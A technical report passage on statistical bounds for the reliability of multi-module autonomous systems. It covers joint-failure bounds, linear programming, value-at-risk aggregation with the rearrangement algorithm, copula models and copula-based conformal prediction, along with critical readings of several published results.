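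For three modules in series, the range is never wider than the smallest overlap, so it matters little when failures are rare. It matters more for redundant modules. Take the three obstacle detectors again, each with a miss probability of 0.0001, and suppose that every pair misses together with probability 0.00006, roughly what an error correlation of 0.6 would produce. All three then miss the same obstacle with probability between 0.00002 and 0.00006, a threefold range. A system that needs two detections out of three fails with probability between 0.00006 and 0.00014. The marginals alone gave an upper limit of 0.00015, so measuring every pair has hardly improved the guarantee. Overlaps raise a redundant system's failure probability, so the team would need upper limits on them, whereas Hunter's bound for a series system uses lower limits.

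### The same bounds in structural engineering

Structural engineers have used these methods for decades, because a building frame can collapse in several ways that depend on the same loads and materials. They usually calculate overlaps from a model of loads and strengths instead of counting failures. In the lecture notes *System Reliability*, Haukaas (2024) writes the probability that all components fail as a multivariate normal probability with one dimension per component. This is difficult to calculate for many components, but a pair needs only two dimensions. Engineers can therefore know the overlap of every pair accurately and still be unable to calculate the failure probability of the whole structure.

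Ove Ditlevsen's bounds of 1979 fill this gap and became a standard tool. The engineer lists the components in some order, and then

$$p_1+\sum_{i\ge2}\max\Big(0,\;p_i-\sum_{j<i}q_{ij}\Big)\;\le\;P(\text{at least one fails})\;\le\;\sum_i p_i-\sum_{i\ge2}\max_{j<i}q_{ij}.$$

The upper bound links each component to the earlier one with which it fails most often. These links form a spanning tree, so the bound can equal Hunter's but never improve on it. It also depends on the order of the components, so perception, planning, control gives 0.0115 and control, planning, perception gives 0.0116. For each component, the lower bound adds its failure probability minus its overlaps with earlier components, or zero if the result is negative. The lower bound is 0.0111 in both orders. If three components each fail with probability $p$ and always fail together, the lower bound equals $p$, the exact answer.

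Ditlevsen's formulas apply to series systems. *Bounds on System Reliability by Linear Programming* (Song and Der Kiureghian, 2003) introduced the field to the linear program over joint patterns, which can handle any arrangement of components.

The drawback is that the number of patterns doubles with each added component, so ten components have 1,024 and thirty have more than a billion. *Multi-scale reliability analysis and updating of complex systems* (2008) splits a large system into parts, each with a manageable program. Chang and Mori (2014), in *A Study of System Reliability Analysis Using Linear Programming*, object that suitable parts can be hard or impossible to find in a general system, and propose a relaxed program instead. A pipeline of three or four software modules has only 8 or 16 patterns, but the number would quickly become unmanageable if the team treated every module at every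 time step as a separate component.

Some formulas fall between Hunter's tree and the full program. Dohmen's *Lower bounds for the probability of a union* describes a family of upper bounds based on graphs, in which a graph without lines gives Boole's inequality and a tree gives Hunter's. *Probability bounds with cherry trees* (2001) adds some of the triple overlaps. Its graphs are built by joining each new module to two existing ones, and any Hunter–Worsley tree can be turned into such a graph with a bound at least as good. For three modules, the graph contains all three pairs and the triple, so the formula is inclusion-exclusion, which is exact.

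### Confidence intervals instead of exact values

Overlaps are estimated from a limited number of tests, so they aren't known exactly. In an August 2026 preprint, Bhardwaj and colleagues put confidence intervals into the linear program. They are independent researchers who also publish AgentAssert, an open-source library that implements the method, so they have an interest in showing that it works. The paper includes full proofs, and the underlying linear program is standard.

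The method first counts how often each module succeeds and how often each chosen group of modules succeeds together. It then computes an exact binomial confidence interval for each corresponding probability, searches every joint distribution consistent with all the intervals, and returns the smallest probability that all the modules succeed. If all the intervals contain the true values, which holds with at least 95% confidence, the true distribution is among those searched, so the result cannot exceed the true probability of success. Each additional group measured makes all the intervals slightly wider, because they share the 5% allowance for error.

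Bhardwaj and colleagues applied this to 717 missions in which four workers, all running the same language model, attempted the same retail and finance tasks. All four succeeded in 53.28% of the missions. The workers ran in parallel rather than in a chain, but a series system also succeeds only when every component does.

The success rates of single workers and pairs, ten frequencies in all, guaranteed a success probability of at least 0.2455. Adding the rates for the four groups of three raised this lower bound to 0.4116. Equivalently, the upper bound on the probability of at least one failure fell from 0.7545 to 0.5884, while the observed rate was 0.4672. The improvement came from using the existing records in more detail, without new missions.

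Bhardwaj and colleagues also ran the program with the observed frequencies treated as exact, which separates the effect of missing overlaps from the effect of limited data. Using singles and pairs, the program bounded the success probability between 0.5077 and 0.5565, and adding triples narrowed this to between 0.5272 and 0.5342. Most of the gap between the guarantee of 0.2455 and the observed 0.5328 is therefore due to the small sample. The program can set every frequency to the unfavourable end of its interval at once, so the errors add up.

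These intervals assume that the missions are independent. Bhardwaj and colleagues found only weak dependence between successive missions. When they recalculated the guarantee as if dependence had reduced the 717 missions to the equivalent of 478 independent ones, it fell from 0.4116 to 0.3847. Failures were very common in these tests, so the 717 missions included many joint failures. In 717 runs of the series example, perception and planning would fail together only about twice, and all three modules would probably never fail together.

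Since all four workers attempted every mission, a simpler option is to count the missions in which all four succeeded and put one confidence limit on that count. The usual binomial calculation gives a limit of about 0.50, well above 0.4116. Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend this direct limit whenever the whole system has run end to end. Li found it tighter than the bound built from separate marginals and overlaps in all 12 configurations tested.

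The program over joint patterns helps when the team has tested modules together only in smaller groups. A car maker might have records of perception running with planning in a simulator, and of planning running with control on a test track, but no records of all three running together. Li mentions stages that come from different vendors or have different release cycles. The measurements can go into one program but, as with the plain sum, only if they describe the same mix of conditions.

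## Bounding a total loss when only the separate loss distributions are known

So far, this report has treated each module as either failing in a run or not. Many quantities in an autonomous system are instead amounts that add up. The delay between a camera frame and the brake command is the sum of the delays in perception, planning and control. A robot's distance from its planned position is at most the size of its localisation error plus the size of its tracking error. Testing the modules separately gives a distribution for each amount but not for the total.

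Most research on such totals comes from banking and insurance, where each amount is usually called a "loss". A yes-or-no failure is a loss that can only be 0 or 1. For graded losses, as with the Fréchet bounds for events, the separate distributions determine only a range of possible answers.

### Value-at-risk and expected shortfall

Let $X_1,\dots,X_n$ be the losses in one run and $S$ their sum. The value-at-risk of $S$ at level $\alpha$ is a quantile, the smallest threshold that the total stays within with probability at least $\alpha$:

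$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(S)=\inf\{s: P(S\le s)\ge\alpha\}.$$

If a robot's position error has a value-at-risk of 30 cm at the 99.9% level, the error exceeds 30 cm in at most one run in a thousand. A failure probability is the chance of crossing a given threshold. Value-at-risk reverses the calculation by fixing that chance and finding the threshold.

Value-at-risk does not depend on how bad the worst runs are. Expected shortfall does, because it averages the value-at-risk over all higher levels:

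$$\mathrm{ES}_\alpha(S)=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 \mathrm{VaR}_\beta(S)\,d\beta.$$

For a loss that varies continuously, the expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst $1-\alpha$ of runs. Two robots can have the same value-at-risk of 30 cm but expected shortfalls of 35 cm and 3 m.

### Why perfect alignment is not always the worst case

Losses are perfectly positively dependent, or comonotonic, when they all rise and fall together, so that the run with the largest perception delay also has the largest planning and control delays. This dependence maximizes the total's expected shortfall but, contrary to what most people would guess, not necessarily its value-at-risk.

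For expected shortfall, consider the worst $1-\alpha$ of runs, ranked by their totals. Over any set of runs of that size, the average of $X_i$ is at most $\mathrm{ES}_\alpha(X_i)$, because $\mathrm{ES}_\alpha(X_i)$ is the average over the runs in which $X_i$ is largest. Adding up the losses gives

$$\mathrm{ES}_\alpha(S)\le\mathrm{ES}_\alpha(X_1)+\dots+\mathrm{ES}_\alpha(X_n).$$

The two sides are equal when the losses are aligned, meaning that the same runs are worst for all of them. *Improved Fréchet bounds and application to VaR estimates* (2016) credits Meilijson and Nádas (1979) with the general theorem behind this, under which alignment is the worst case for every convex risk measure, including expected shortfall.

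Value-at-risk depends only on the smallest total among the worst runs. Suppose three losses each take the values 1, 2 and 3 equally often in the worst 0.1% of runs. The table shows two ways to combine them.

| Part of the tail | Aligned losses | Total | Rearranged losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 6 |
| Second third | 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 2, 3, 1 | 6 |
| Last third | 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 3, 1, 2 | 6 |

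When the losses are aligned, the total passes 3 at the edge of the tail and reaches 9 only in the last third. Rearranging them makes every total in the tail 6, which doubles the value-at-risk at the 99.9% level from 3 to 6 without changing the distribution of any loss. The average total in the tail is 6 in both cases. Because the smallest total cannot exceed the average, no arrangement can give a value-at-risk above 6.

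The same reasoning shows that the value-at-risk of any total is at most the sum of the separate expected shortfalls. The worst value-at-risk approaches this limit when the large losses are spread evenly over the bad runs, so that a very large loss in one place comes with large but less extreme losses elsewhere.

### The rearrangement algorithm

Real distributions have too many values to rearrange by hand. Giovanni Puccetti and Ludger Rüschendorf published an algorithm for this in 2012, and *Model uncertainty and VaR aggregation* (Embrechts, Puccetti and Rüschendorf, 2013) used it to compute bounds for portfolios with many losses. The algorithm works as follows.

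1. Keep only the upper tail of each loss, from level $\alpha$ to 1, and cut it into $N$ slices of equal probability. Write one value from each slice into a column, which gives a table with $N$ rows and one column per loss.
2. Shuffle each column at random.
3. Take the first column and reorder it opposite to the sum of the other columns, so that its largest value goes in the row where the others add up to the least. Do the same for every other column in turn.
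4. Repeat step 3 until no column changes.
5. Read off the smallest row sum, which approximates the worst value-at-risk.

The worst case depends only on the tails, because losses below level $\alpha$ are too small to affect it however they combine. To find the best case, the algorithm instead rearranges the parts of the distributions below $\alpha$ and takes the largest row sum.

In the small example, suppose the shuffle leaves the first and third columns as 1, 2, 3 and the second as 2, 3, 1. The second and third columns add up row by row to 3, 5 and 4, so the first column becomes 3, 1, 2, and every row sum is 6 after a single reordering.

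Without the shuffle in step 2, the algorithm can stop too early. If all three columns start as 1, 2, 3, the first becomes 3, 2, 1, which gives row sums of 5, 6 and 7. For each of the other two columns, the remaining columns now add up to 4 in every row, so the algorithm moves nothing and reports 5, although the true worst case is 6. Several random starts make this less likely but cannot rule it out, so the algorithm can still report a worst case that is too low and make a system look safer than it is. The sum of the expected shortfalls is never too low, so a cautious engineer can quote it instead.

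The error is usually small. *Risk bounds and partial dependence information* (Rüschendorf, 2016) compares the algorithm with an exact solution for 648 losses with identical heavy-tailed distributions. At the 99.9% level, the exact worst value-at-risk is 40,303, and the algorithm gives a range of 40,201 to 40,468. It gives a range because it runs twice, once with the value at the lower end of each slice and once with the value at the upper end. *Improved Algorithms for Computing Worst Value-at-Risk* (2015) proposes an adaptive version to address the numerical difficulties.

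### How wide the ranges are

The dependence-uncertainty spread is the difference between the largest and smallest value-at-risk that the separate distributions allow. Embrechts, Puccetti and colleagues (2014), in *An Academic Response to Basel 3.5*, calculate it for portfolios like those that banks use for operational risk, such as losses from fraud or system breakdowns. Their main example has eight business lines, each with the Pareto distribution $P(X>x)=(1+x)^{-2}$, whose heavy tail makes very large losses fairly common. The value-at-risk level is 99.9%, which banking rules prescribed at the time. Another example mixes equal numbers of Pareto, exponential and log-normal losses, the last two with lighter tails.

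| Portfolio | Smallest value-at-risk | Aligned losses | Largest value-at-risk | Sum of expected shortfalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Pareto losses | 31 | 245 | 465 | 498 |
| 56 Pareto losses | 53 | 1,715 | 3,454 | 3,486 |
| 3 mixed losses | 31 | 60 | 77 | 100 |
| 60 mixed losses | 71 | 1,190 | 1,982 | 2,006 |

For the eight Pareto losses, the largest possible value is fifteen times the smallest. Banks often reported the aligned figure as an upper limit and then deducted 10 to 30% because the losses would not all occur together. In the example, this would give a capital charge of about 170 to 220, less than half the 465 possible with the same eight distributions.

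The sum of the expected shortfalls is close to the worst value-at-risk when there are many losses. It is 1% too high for 56 Pareto losses but 30% too high for the three mixed ones. For many similar losses, the worst case is therefore about the aligned case multiplied by the ratio of expected shortfall to value-at-risk for a single loss. At the 99.9% level, this ratio is 2.03 for the Pareto distribution above, 1.41 for a Pareto distribution with exponent 4, and 1.14 for an exponential distribution. So with light tails, adding up the separate values-at-risk understates the worst case only slightly.

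Expected shortfall also has a narrower range, from 178 to 498 for the eight Pareto losses, a factor of less than three. Embrechts and colleagues prefer it for adding up losses whenever the average loss is finite. Their one argument for value-at-risk is that a claim about it is easy to check by counting how often the total exceeded the stated threshold, whereas checking expected shortfall requires a model of the tail.

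### What a variance limit adds

A team that has run the whole system may know roughly how much the total varies, even if it has seen too few extreme runs to estimate the tail. If the total has mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation of at most $s$, then

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(S)\le\mu+s\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}}.$$

Suppose that the total is at least $v$ in a share $1-\alpha$ of runs. The other runs must then average less than $\mu$ to keep the overall mean at $\mu$. The variance is smallest when the total is exactly $v$ in the first group of runs and constant in the rest, which gives a variance of $(v-\mu)^2(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. Requiring this to be at most $s^2$ gives the formula. The formula uses no information about the separate distributions, so the sum of the expected shortfalls may be lower, and the engineer can use the smaller of the two limits.

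Rüschendorf reports both bounds for 100 Pareto losses with exponent 3 at the 99.5% level. The separate distributions alone allow a value-at-risk of up to 741. Limiting the variance of the total to that of uncorrelated losses lowers this bound to 163, but a variance limit that corresponds to a correlation of 0.3 between every pair lowers it only to 676. The exact formulas give 777 instead of 741 and 172 instead of 163, probably because the numerical calculation cuts an infinite tail into finitely many slices and drops its far end.

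The benefit is much smaller with fewer losses. The next table applies the exact formulas to the same Pareto distribution, setting the variance of the total to what it would be if the losses were uncorrelated.

| Number of losses | Sum of expected shortfalls | Limit from the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.5 | 18.3 |
| 3 | 23.3 | 22.7 |
| 10 | 77.7 | 43.6 |
| 100 | 777 | 172 |

For a pipeline of three modules with such losses, finding that the losses are uncorrelated would improve the guarantee by about 3%. This agrees with Embrechts and colleagues' warning that the worst value-at-risk may still occur when losses are uncorrelated, because an overall correlation gives little information about the tail.

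The variance limit is more useful for large collections of yes-or-no failures. In another example, Rüschendorf considers 10,000 loans, each of which defaults with probability 4.9%. At the 95% level, the share of loans that default could be anywhere from 0 to 98%, because all the defaults might fall in the same 5% of cases. A variance limit based on a correlation of 0.0157 between defaults narrows the range to 4.3–16%. Three standard industry models all gave about 10%, so the differences between them reflected little of the remaining uncertainty.

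Testing losses in pairs also narrows the range, by an amount that depends on the results. For 600 Pareto losses with exponent 2, the worst possible value-at-risk at the 99.9% level is about 37,300 when only the separate distributions are known. If tests of 300 separate pairs show that each pair is independent, this upper limit falls to 26,800. If they show that each pair is perfectly aligned, it falls only to 33,700. Rüschendorf found that, in general, evidence of positive dependence raises the lower limit but typically leaves the upper limit unchanged. Evidence that two modules' errors tend to grow together therefore adds little support to a safety claim about their sum. Evidence that groups of losses are independent is more useful. *Reduction of Value-at-Risk bounds via independence and variance information* (Puccetti, Rüschendorf and colleagues, 2015) reports strong improvements in several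 insurance examples.

Even if a joint model is reliable for almost all outcomes, it may not bound the extreme quantiles of the total loss tightly. Bernard and Vanduffel (2015), in *A New Approach to Assessing Model Risk in High Dimensions*, separate the outcomes for which the data support the fitted model from those for which they do not. In one example with 20 uncorrelated, normally distributed losses, they trust the model when every loss lies between its 0.05% and 99.95% quantiles, which excludes about 2% of outcomes. The model gives a standard deviation of 4.47 for the total, but any value from 4.40 to 5.65 is possible. Value-at-risk at the 99.9% level can be far more uncertain, because the worst 0.1% of outcomes can all lie within the untrusted 2%.

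### Formulas in place of the algorithm

The convolution bounds replace the search for a worst arrangement with a formula. For each loss, choose a share of runs $a_i\ge0$ to set aside, and let $u>0$ be the share left over, so that $a_1+\dots+a_n+u=1-\alpha$. Then

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(S)\le\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{1}{u}\int_{a_i}^{a_i+u}\mathrm{VaR}_{1-p}(X_i)\,dp.$$

Each term is the average of one loss over a band of its tail that excludes its most extreme values. The proof starts with the runs in which the total is at least $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(S)$, which make up a share $1-\alpha$ of all runs. Discarding those in which any loss is among the highest share $a_i$ of its values removes at most $a_1+\dots+a_n$, by Boole's inequality, so a share of at least $u$ remains. In the remaining runs, the total is still at least $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(S)$, and the average of each loss is at most its term in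 the formula.

If every $a_i$ is zero, the formula gives the sum of the expected shortfalls. Other choices can give a lower limit. Every choice gives a valid limit, so stopping the search too early only makes the limit looser. For the eight Pareto losses, the best choice sets aside 1/56 of the tail for each loss and lowers the limit from 498 to 465, which is the exact worst case.

*Convolution Bounds on Quantile Aggregation* (2020, final version 2025) also bounds averages of the value-at-risk over a range of levels. These bounds are exact if each loss has a decreasing probability density, and slightly loose in the paper's examples with increasing densities. *Extended Convolution Bounds on the Fréchet Problem* (Liu, Liu and Teng, 2025) derives another formula that is exact when the densities increase in the upper tail, as they might for an error whose values cluster near a physical limit.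 It also bounds the difference between two quantiles of the total, which measures how much the total varies.

### Uncertain distributions and other functions

All these methods treat the separate distributions as known exactly, but a finite test gives only limits on them. Probability bound analysis represents each uncertain quantity by a probability box, a pair of curves that enclose its true cumulative distribution. Because the total grows with each loss, an engineer can run the rearrangement algorithm on the more pessimistic curve of each box, which takes little extra work.

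Outputs that are not sums, such as stopping distance as a function of speed and road friction, are harder to bound. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, 2026) gives a method for any model that a computer can evaluate. The method cuts each input's probability scale into slices and finds the interval of values that each slice could represent. Each combination of one slice per input defines a box of possible inputs, and the method finds the smallest and largest output within each box. A linear program, similar to Hailperin's for failure events, then finds the box probabilities that make the output distribution as good or as bad as possible while keeping each slice's probability fixed.

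Earlier applications of probability bound analysis often assumed that the inputs were independent. Iskandar's framework allows unknown dependence, a specified copula, or a mixture of uncertain and exactly known inputs. In its example decision model, analyses that ignored or simplified dependence gave narrower output ranges. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of inputs. Dividing each of five inputs into 20 slices makes 3.2 million boxes, and each box needs its own search for the smallest and largest output.

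### When failure events are enough

Delay is one of the few quantities in an autonomy pipeline that is exactly the sum of the modules' contributions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that perception, planning and control each have an exponentially distributed delay with a mean of 10 milliseconds. The total delay that the pipeline exceeds in at most one run in a thousand depends on the method used to combine the three distributions.

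| Method | Delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Assume independent delays | 112 |
| Assume aligned delays | 207 |
| Exact worst case | 235 |
| Add the expected shortfalls | 237 |
| Give each module a limit and use the union bound | 240 |

The last row can be computed from failure events alone. Each module has a limit of 80 milliseconds, which it exceeds with probability about 1 in 3,000. By Boole's inequality, the probability that any module exceeds its limit is at most 1 in 1,000, and if none does, the total is at most 240 milliseconds. The exact worst case is only 2% lower. For two losses, the best division of the total into separate limits gives the exact worst case, as G. D. Makarov and Rüschendorf showed independently in the early 1980s.

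The union bound is much looser for sums of many heavy-tailed losses. For the eight Pareto losses, using equal limits gives a bound of 708 on the total, while the exact worst case is 465. The graded methods are therefore most useful for long sums, such as repair costs across a fleet or drift that accumulates over many legs of a route. They are also the only choice when it matters how far the loss exceeds the threshold, because totals of 241 milliseconds and two seconds count as the same failure event.

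Position errors are harder to treat as losses that add up, because they have directions and may cancel. The sum of their sizes still gives a valid bound on the total error, but the bound can be far too high if the errors usually point in different directions. Failure events are the natural choice when a module's error causes harm only if it crosses a fixed limit, as with a missed obstacle, which accurate steering cannot make up for.

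## Fitting a copula to the joint failures

The worst-case methods for losses allow every possible relation between the modules, however unlikely. Engineers who fit a dependence model object that test logs already show how the errors are related, and that ignoring this evidence makes the bounds too loose. *Copula Conformal Prediction for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting* (Sun and Yu, 2022) applied the union bound to forecasts of another car's next three seconds and got regions that could cover every lane of the road, too large for a planner to use. Assuming independence can instead hide risk, and *Confidence Intervals for the Reliability of Dependent Systems* (Bru-Cordero, Castro and colleagues, 2025) notes that reliability studies often do so for mathematical convenience.

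A copula describes the dependence separately from each module's own error distribution, so engineers can estimate the two from different data.

### Sklar's theorem

The rank of an error is the share of runs in which the error is the same size or smaller. For a continuous error $X$ with distribution function $F$, the rank $F(X)$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A copula $C$ is the joint distribution function of several such ranks. For two modules, $C(u,v)$ is the probability that the first module's rank is at most $u$ and the second's is at most $v$.

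In 1959 Abe Sklar proved that for every joint distribution function $F$ with marginals $F_1,\dots,F_n$ there is a copula such that

$$F(x_1,\dots,x_n)=C(F_1(x_1),\dots,F_n(x_n)).$$

The converse of the theorem also holds, so any copula combined with any marginals gives a valid joint distribution. An engineer can take each module's error distribution from its own tests and add the dependence afterwards. If the marginals are continuous, only one copula fits a given joint distribution. Otherwise the copula is unique only at the values that the marginal distribution functions take.

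### Five common copulas

The table gives the copulas for two modules, where a high rank means a large error. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rank into the matching value of a standard normal variable, and $\Phi_\rho$ is the joint distribution function of two such variables with correlation $\rho$. The functions $t_\nu$ and $t_{\nu,\rho}$ are the corresponding distribution functions for Student's t distribution, whose tails get heavier as $\nu$ decreases.

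| Copula | $C(u,v)$ | Which extremes coincide |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | $uv$ | None, except by chance |
| Gaussian, $-1<\rho<1$ | $\Phi_\rho(\Phi^{-1}(u),\Phi^{-1}(v))$ | Moderately large errors coincide if $\rho>0$, but the link fades as errors become more extreme |
| Student-t | $t_{\nu,\rho}(t_\nu^{-1}(u),t_\nu^{-1}(v))$ | Very large errors coincide, and so do very small ones, even if $\rho=0$ |
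| Clayton, $\theta>0$ | $(u^{-\theta}+v^{-\theta}-1)^{-1/\theta}$ | Very small errors coincide, very large ones only slightly more than by chance |
| Gumbel, $\theta>1$ | $\exp\!\big(-[(-\ln u)^\theta+(-\ln v)^\theta]^{1/\theta}\big)$ | Very large errors coincide, very small ones much less |

The choice of copula depends on whether high or low scores indicate danger. If the score measured the remaining safety margin, low values would be dangerous, and the Clayton copula would make them cluster. Bru-Cordero and colleagues apply a Gumbel copula to the probabilities that two components survive past given times. These probabilities are high at early times, so their model makes early failures cluster.

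### One number for two yes-or-no failures

Suppose that each module fails when its error exceeds a fixed limit, which happens with probability $p_1$ for the first module and $p_2$ for the second. Neither fails with probability $C(1-p_1,1-p_2)$, so

$$P(A\cap B)=p_1+p_2-1+C(1-p_1,1-p_2).$$

In the series example, perception and planning fail with probabilities 0.010 and 0.004 and overlap with probability 0.003, so $C(0.990,0.996)=0.989$. This is the only value of the copula that affects this pair. A Gumbel copula with $\theta=1.81$ gives this value, and so do Gaussian, Student-t and Clayton copulas with suitable parameters. Yes-or-no records are therefore not enough to distinguish the families, and a team that has already measured the overlap gains nothing by fitting a copula to it.

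A copula is useful when joint failures are too rare to count. Most modules make small errors in every run, and a continuous severity score records how large each one is. The team fits a copula family to the severity scores of thousands of harmless errors and assumes that the same family also describes the rare large ones.

1. Choose a score for each module that crosses a fixed limit exactly when the module fails, such as the error in a measured distance. Record all the scores in the same runs.
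2. Replace each score by its rank among the $n$ recorded runs, divided by $n+1$ to keep it below 1.
3. Choose a family and find the parameter that gives the observed combinations of ranks the highest probability density. Statisticians call this maximum pseudo-likelihood.
4. Put the modules' failure probabilities into the formula for $P(A\cap B)$.

The last step also works with upper bounds on the modules' failure probabilities, because under a given copula, raising a module's failure probability never lowers the probability that both modules fail or the probability that at least one fails.

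In the redundant example, 10,000 demands would contain about one miss per detector and probably no joint miss, but they would contain 10,000 pairs of scores. Suppose that when two demands are compared, the one with the larger error on the first detector also has the larger error on the second in 75% of cases. Kendall's tau, the share of comparisons that agree minus the share that disagree, is then 0.5. For a Gumbel copula tau equals $1-1/\theta$, so $\theta=2$, which is a quick substitute for step 3. Since $C(u,u)=u^{\sqrt2}$ for this copula, both detectors miss with probability

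$$0.0002-1+0.9999^{\sqrt2}\approx0.000059.$$

This is about three fifths of the Fréchet upper bound. A Clayton copula with the same tau gives about 0.00000003, roughly 2,000 times less, so the estimate depends heavily on the choice of copula family.

The first step also requires runs that continue after one module has failed. Bru-Cordero and colleagues study systems that stop at the first failure, and warn that records from these systems make it hard to separate direct dependence between components from hidden differences between units that affect both components.

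With three or more modules, the usual Gumbel and Clayton copulas have a single parameter for the whole system, but the strength of dependence can differ between pairs. In the series example, the overlap of perception and control requires $\theta=1.21$ and that of perception and planning requires 1.81, so no single Gumbel copula matches both. Gaussian and Student-t copulas have a separate correlation for every pair.

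### Judging the danger of a perception error

A car that braked for every perception error would be unusable. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) presents an alarm for errors that make the car's planned path dangerous. After a monitor detects a perception failure, the method requires plausible alternative scenes, such as one with an obstacle that the radar detected and the camera missed. A prediction network samples possible futures for the perceived scene and the alternatives, and each future gets a score that rises with danger.

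Let $A$ be the cost in the perceived scene and $B$ the cost in an alternative one. The limit is the cost that $A$ stays within with probability $p$, and $v$ is the probability that $B$ stays within the same limit. The risk is the probability that $B$ exceeds the limit given that $A$ does not, which by Sklar's theorem is

$$R(p)=1-\frac{C(p,v)}{p}.$$

The samples of $A$ and $B$ come from separate simulations, so they carry no information about $C$. Antonante and colleagues therefore fit no family. They use the theorem only to show that some copula exists, and then apply the Fréchet bounds:

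$$1-\frac{\min(p,v)}{p}\;\le\;R(p)\;\le\;1-\frac{\max(0,\,p+v-1)}{p}.$$

They add a margin for sampling error, and the alarm sounds when the lower limit exceeds 0.9.

They tested the alarm on 100 simulated driving scenes they had designed by hand, with faults such as missed obstacles and wrong velocities. A scene counted as dangerous if it ended in a collision. With the best settings, the alarm caught 22 of 24 collisions and gave 5 false alarms in the other 76 scenes. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of collisions caught, was 0.86. A rule based on the predicted probability of collision scored 0.43, and an analysis that assumed the other vehicles would try to collide scored 0.39. On average, the alarm sounded 4.7 seconds before the collision.

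This success is little evidence that modelling dependence helps. Antonante and colleagues say the key difference from the collision-probability rule is the dependence between the two scenes, but their bounds hold for every copula, so the alarm uses no information about dependence. The gain more likely comes from judging each alternative scene against the perceived one instead of against a fixed threshold.

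The best result also falls outside the stated guarantee. It uses $p=0.99$ with 1,000 samples and 90% confidence, which gives a sampling margin of 0.039. Adding the margin to 0.99 gives a probability above 1, so the published formula has no finite cost limit and the alarm could never sound. The software must handle this case differently. At $p=0.95$, where the formula works, the F1 score was 0.79, still well above the scores of the two alternatives.

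### Smaller prediction regions than the union bound

Conformal prediction uses a predictor's errors on held-out examples to construct regions that contain the true value with at least a chosen probability $1-\alpha$. It assumes that the new example and the held-out ones are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. For a single output and $n$ held-out errors, the region's half-width is the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$-th smallest error. The new error is equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$ errors, so it stays within this half-width with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

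A forecast with several outputs or time steps fails if any of its intervals misses the true value, just as a series system fails if any module does. To keep the total failure probability at 10% over 16 outputs, the union bound allows each interval to miss with probability 0.625%. Independence allows 0.656%. With a Gumbel copula and equal allowances, each one is

$$1-0.9^{\,1/16^{1/\theta}},$$

which is 2.6% for $\theta=2$. A larger allowance means a shorter interval.

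*Copula-based conformal prediction for Multi-Target Regression* (Messoudi, Destercke and Rousseau, 2021) compares the independence, Gumbel and empirical copulas on eight data sets with 2 to 16 outputs. The empirical copula has no parameters and is the share of held-out examples whose ranks all lie below the given values. The baseline is independence, but this gives almost the same allowances as the union bound, as shown above.

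With a 90% target, the empirical copula gave a smaller median region than assuming independence did on seven of the eight data sets. On one with 16 outputs, the region's volume was 131 times smaller, which corresponds to intervals about 26% shorter on average across the 16 dimensions. On the remaining data set, whose two outputs appeared to be independent, the region was 47% larger.

The empirical copula's coverage, averaged over all target levels, was below the target on six of the eight data sets. The shortfall was at most 1.4 percentage points on five of them. The published table gives 13.5 points for the sixth, but Messoudi and colleagues describe its coverage as exact, so one of the two must be wrong. They suggest the Gumbel copula for users who prefer to err on the side of caution.

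Sun and Yu developed a version for time series. They assume that the recorded trajectories are independent, although the steps within each are related. Half of the held-out trajectories give the distribution of errors at each time step, and the other half give the empirical copula of their ranks. The method then finds the smallest rank limits, one per step, that together contain enough of the second half, and converts them back into distances. With a 90% target, it compared with the union bound as follows.

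| Task | Time steps | Coverage, union bound | Region size, union bound | Coverage, copula | Region size, copula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated particles, low noise | 25 | 97.3% | 1.97 | 91.3% | 1.08 |
| Simulated particles, high noise | 25 | 94.5% | 5.80 | 90.6% | 5.27 |
| Simulated drone | 10 | 91.6% | 32.2 | 90.0% | 17.1 |
| Daily COVID-19 cases | 50 | 95.4% | 610 | 90.5% | 409 |
| Recorded car trajectories | 30 | 98.8% | 397 | 90.2% | 127 |

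The regions shrank by 9% to 68%. For the car trajectories they are circles, and a circle with 68% less area is about 43% narrower. The low-noise particle result is probably overstated, because the 1.97 matches the paper's appendix entry for a different forecasting network. With the same network, the union bound's region is 1.2, so the copula's region is only 10% smaller. Sun and Yu also ran the 2021 method on these tasks, and its coverage was below 90% on four of the five.

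### Which guarantees survive an ill-fitting copula

Each interval stays within its own allowance even if the copula is wrong, so Boole's inequality still bounds the probability that any interval misses. If a Gumbel copula with $\theta=2$ sets the allowances for 16 outputs at 2.6% each, that probability is at most 41.6% whatever the true dependence, so a region advertised as covering 90% is guaranteed to cover only 58%. *Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction with Applications to Imaging Inverse Problems* (2025) warns that dependent errors can also break the joint coverage promised under independence. For these 16 outputs the harm is small, because assuming independence sets each allowance at 0.656%, which bounds the joint failure probability at 10.5% instead of the intended 10%.

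More data cannot correct for choosing the wrong family of parametric copula. The empirical copula does converge to the true one, but Rousseau and Messoudi (2026), two of the three inventors of the 2021 method, acknowledge in *Scaling-Score Conformal Prediction for Multi-Target Regression* that the method has no finite-sample guarantee.

Sun and Yu claim a finite-sample guarantee for their version, and the minimax paper credits them with one, but a small example contradicts it. Take two time steps with independent errors, a 90% target and nine trajectories in the second half of the held-out data. The method requires the region to contain all nine trajectories, so the limit at each step is the largest of the nine errors at that step. A new trajectory's error stays below the limit with probability 0.9 at each step, and at both steps with probability $0.9^2=0.81$, which is below the target. The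 proof assumes that the trajectories' lists of errors can be ranked in a single order, but one trajectory can have a larger error than another at the first step and a smaller error at the second.

The guarantee holds again if the method uses the same rank limit at every step. Each trajectory then has a single score, its highest rank over all steps, and the ordinary conformal argument applies because the ranks come from the other half of the data. In the small case, coverage rises to 0.90. Sun and Yu also tested this variant and found no significant difference in coverage or region size.

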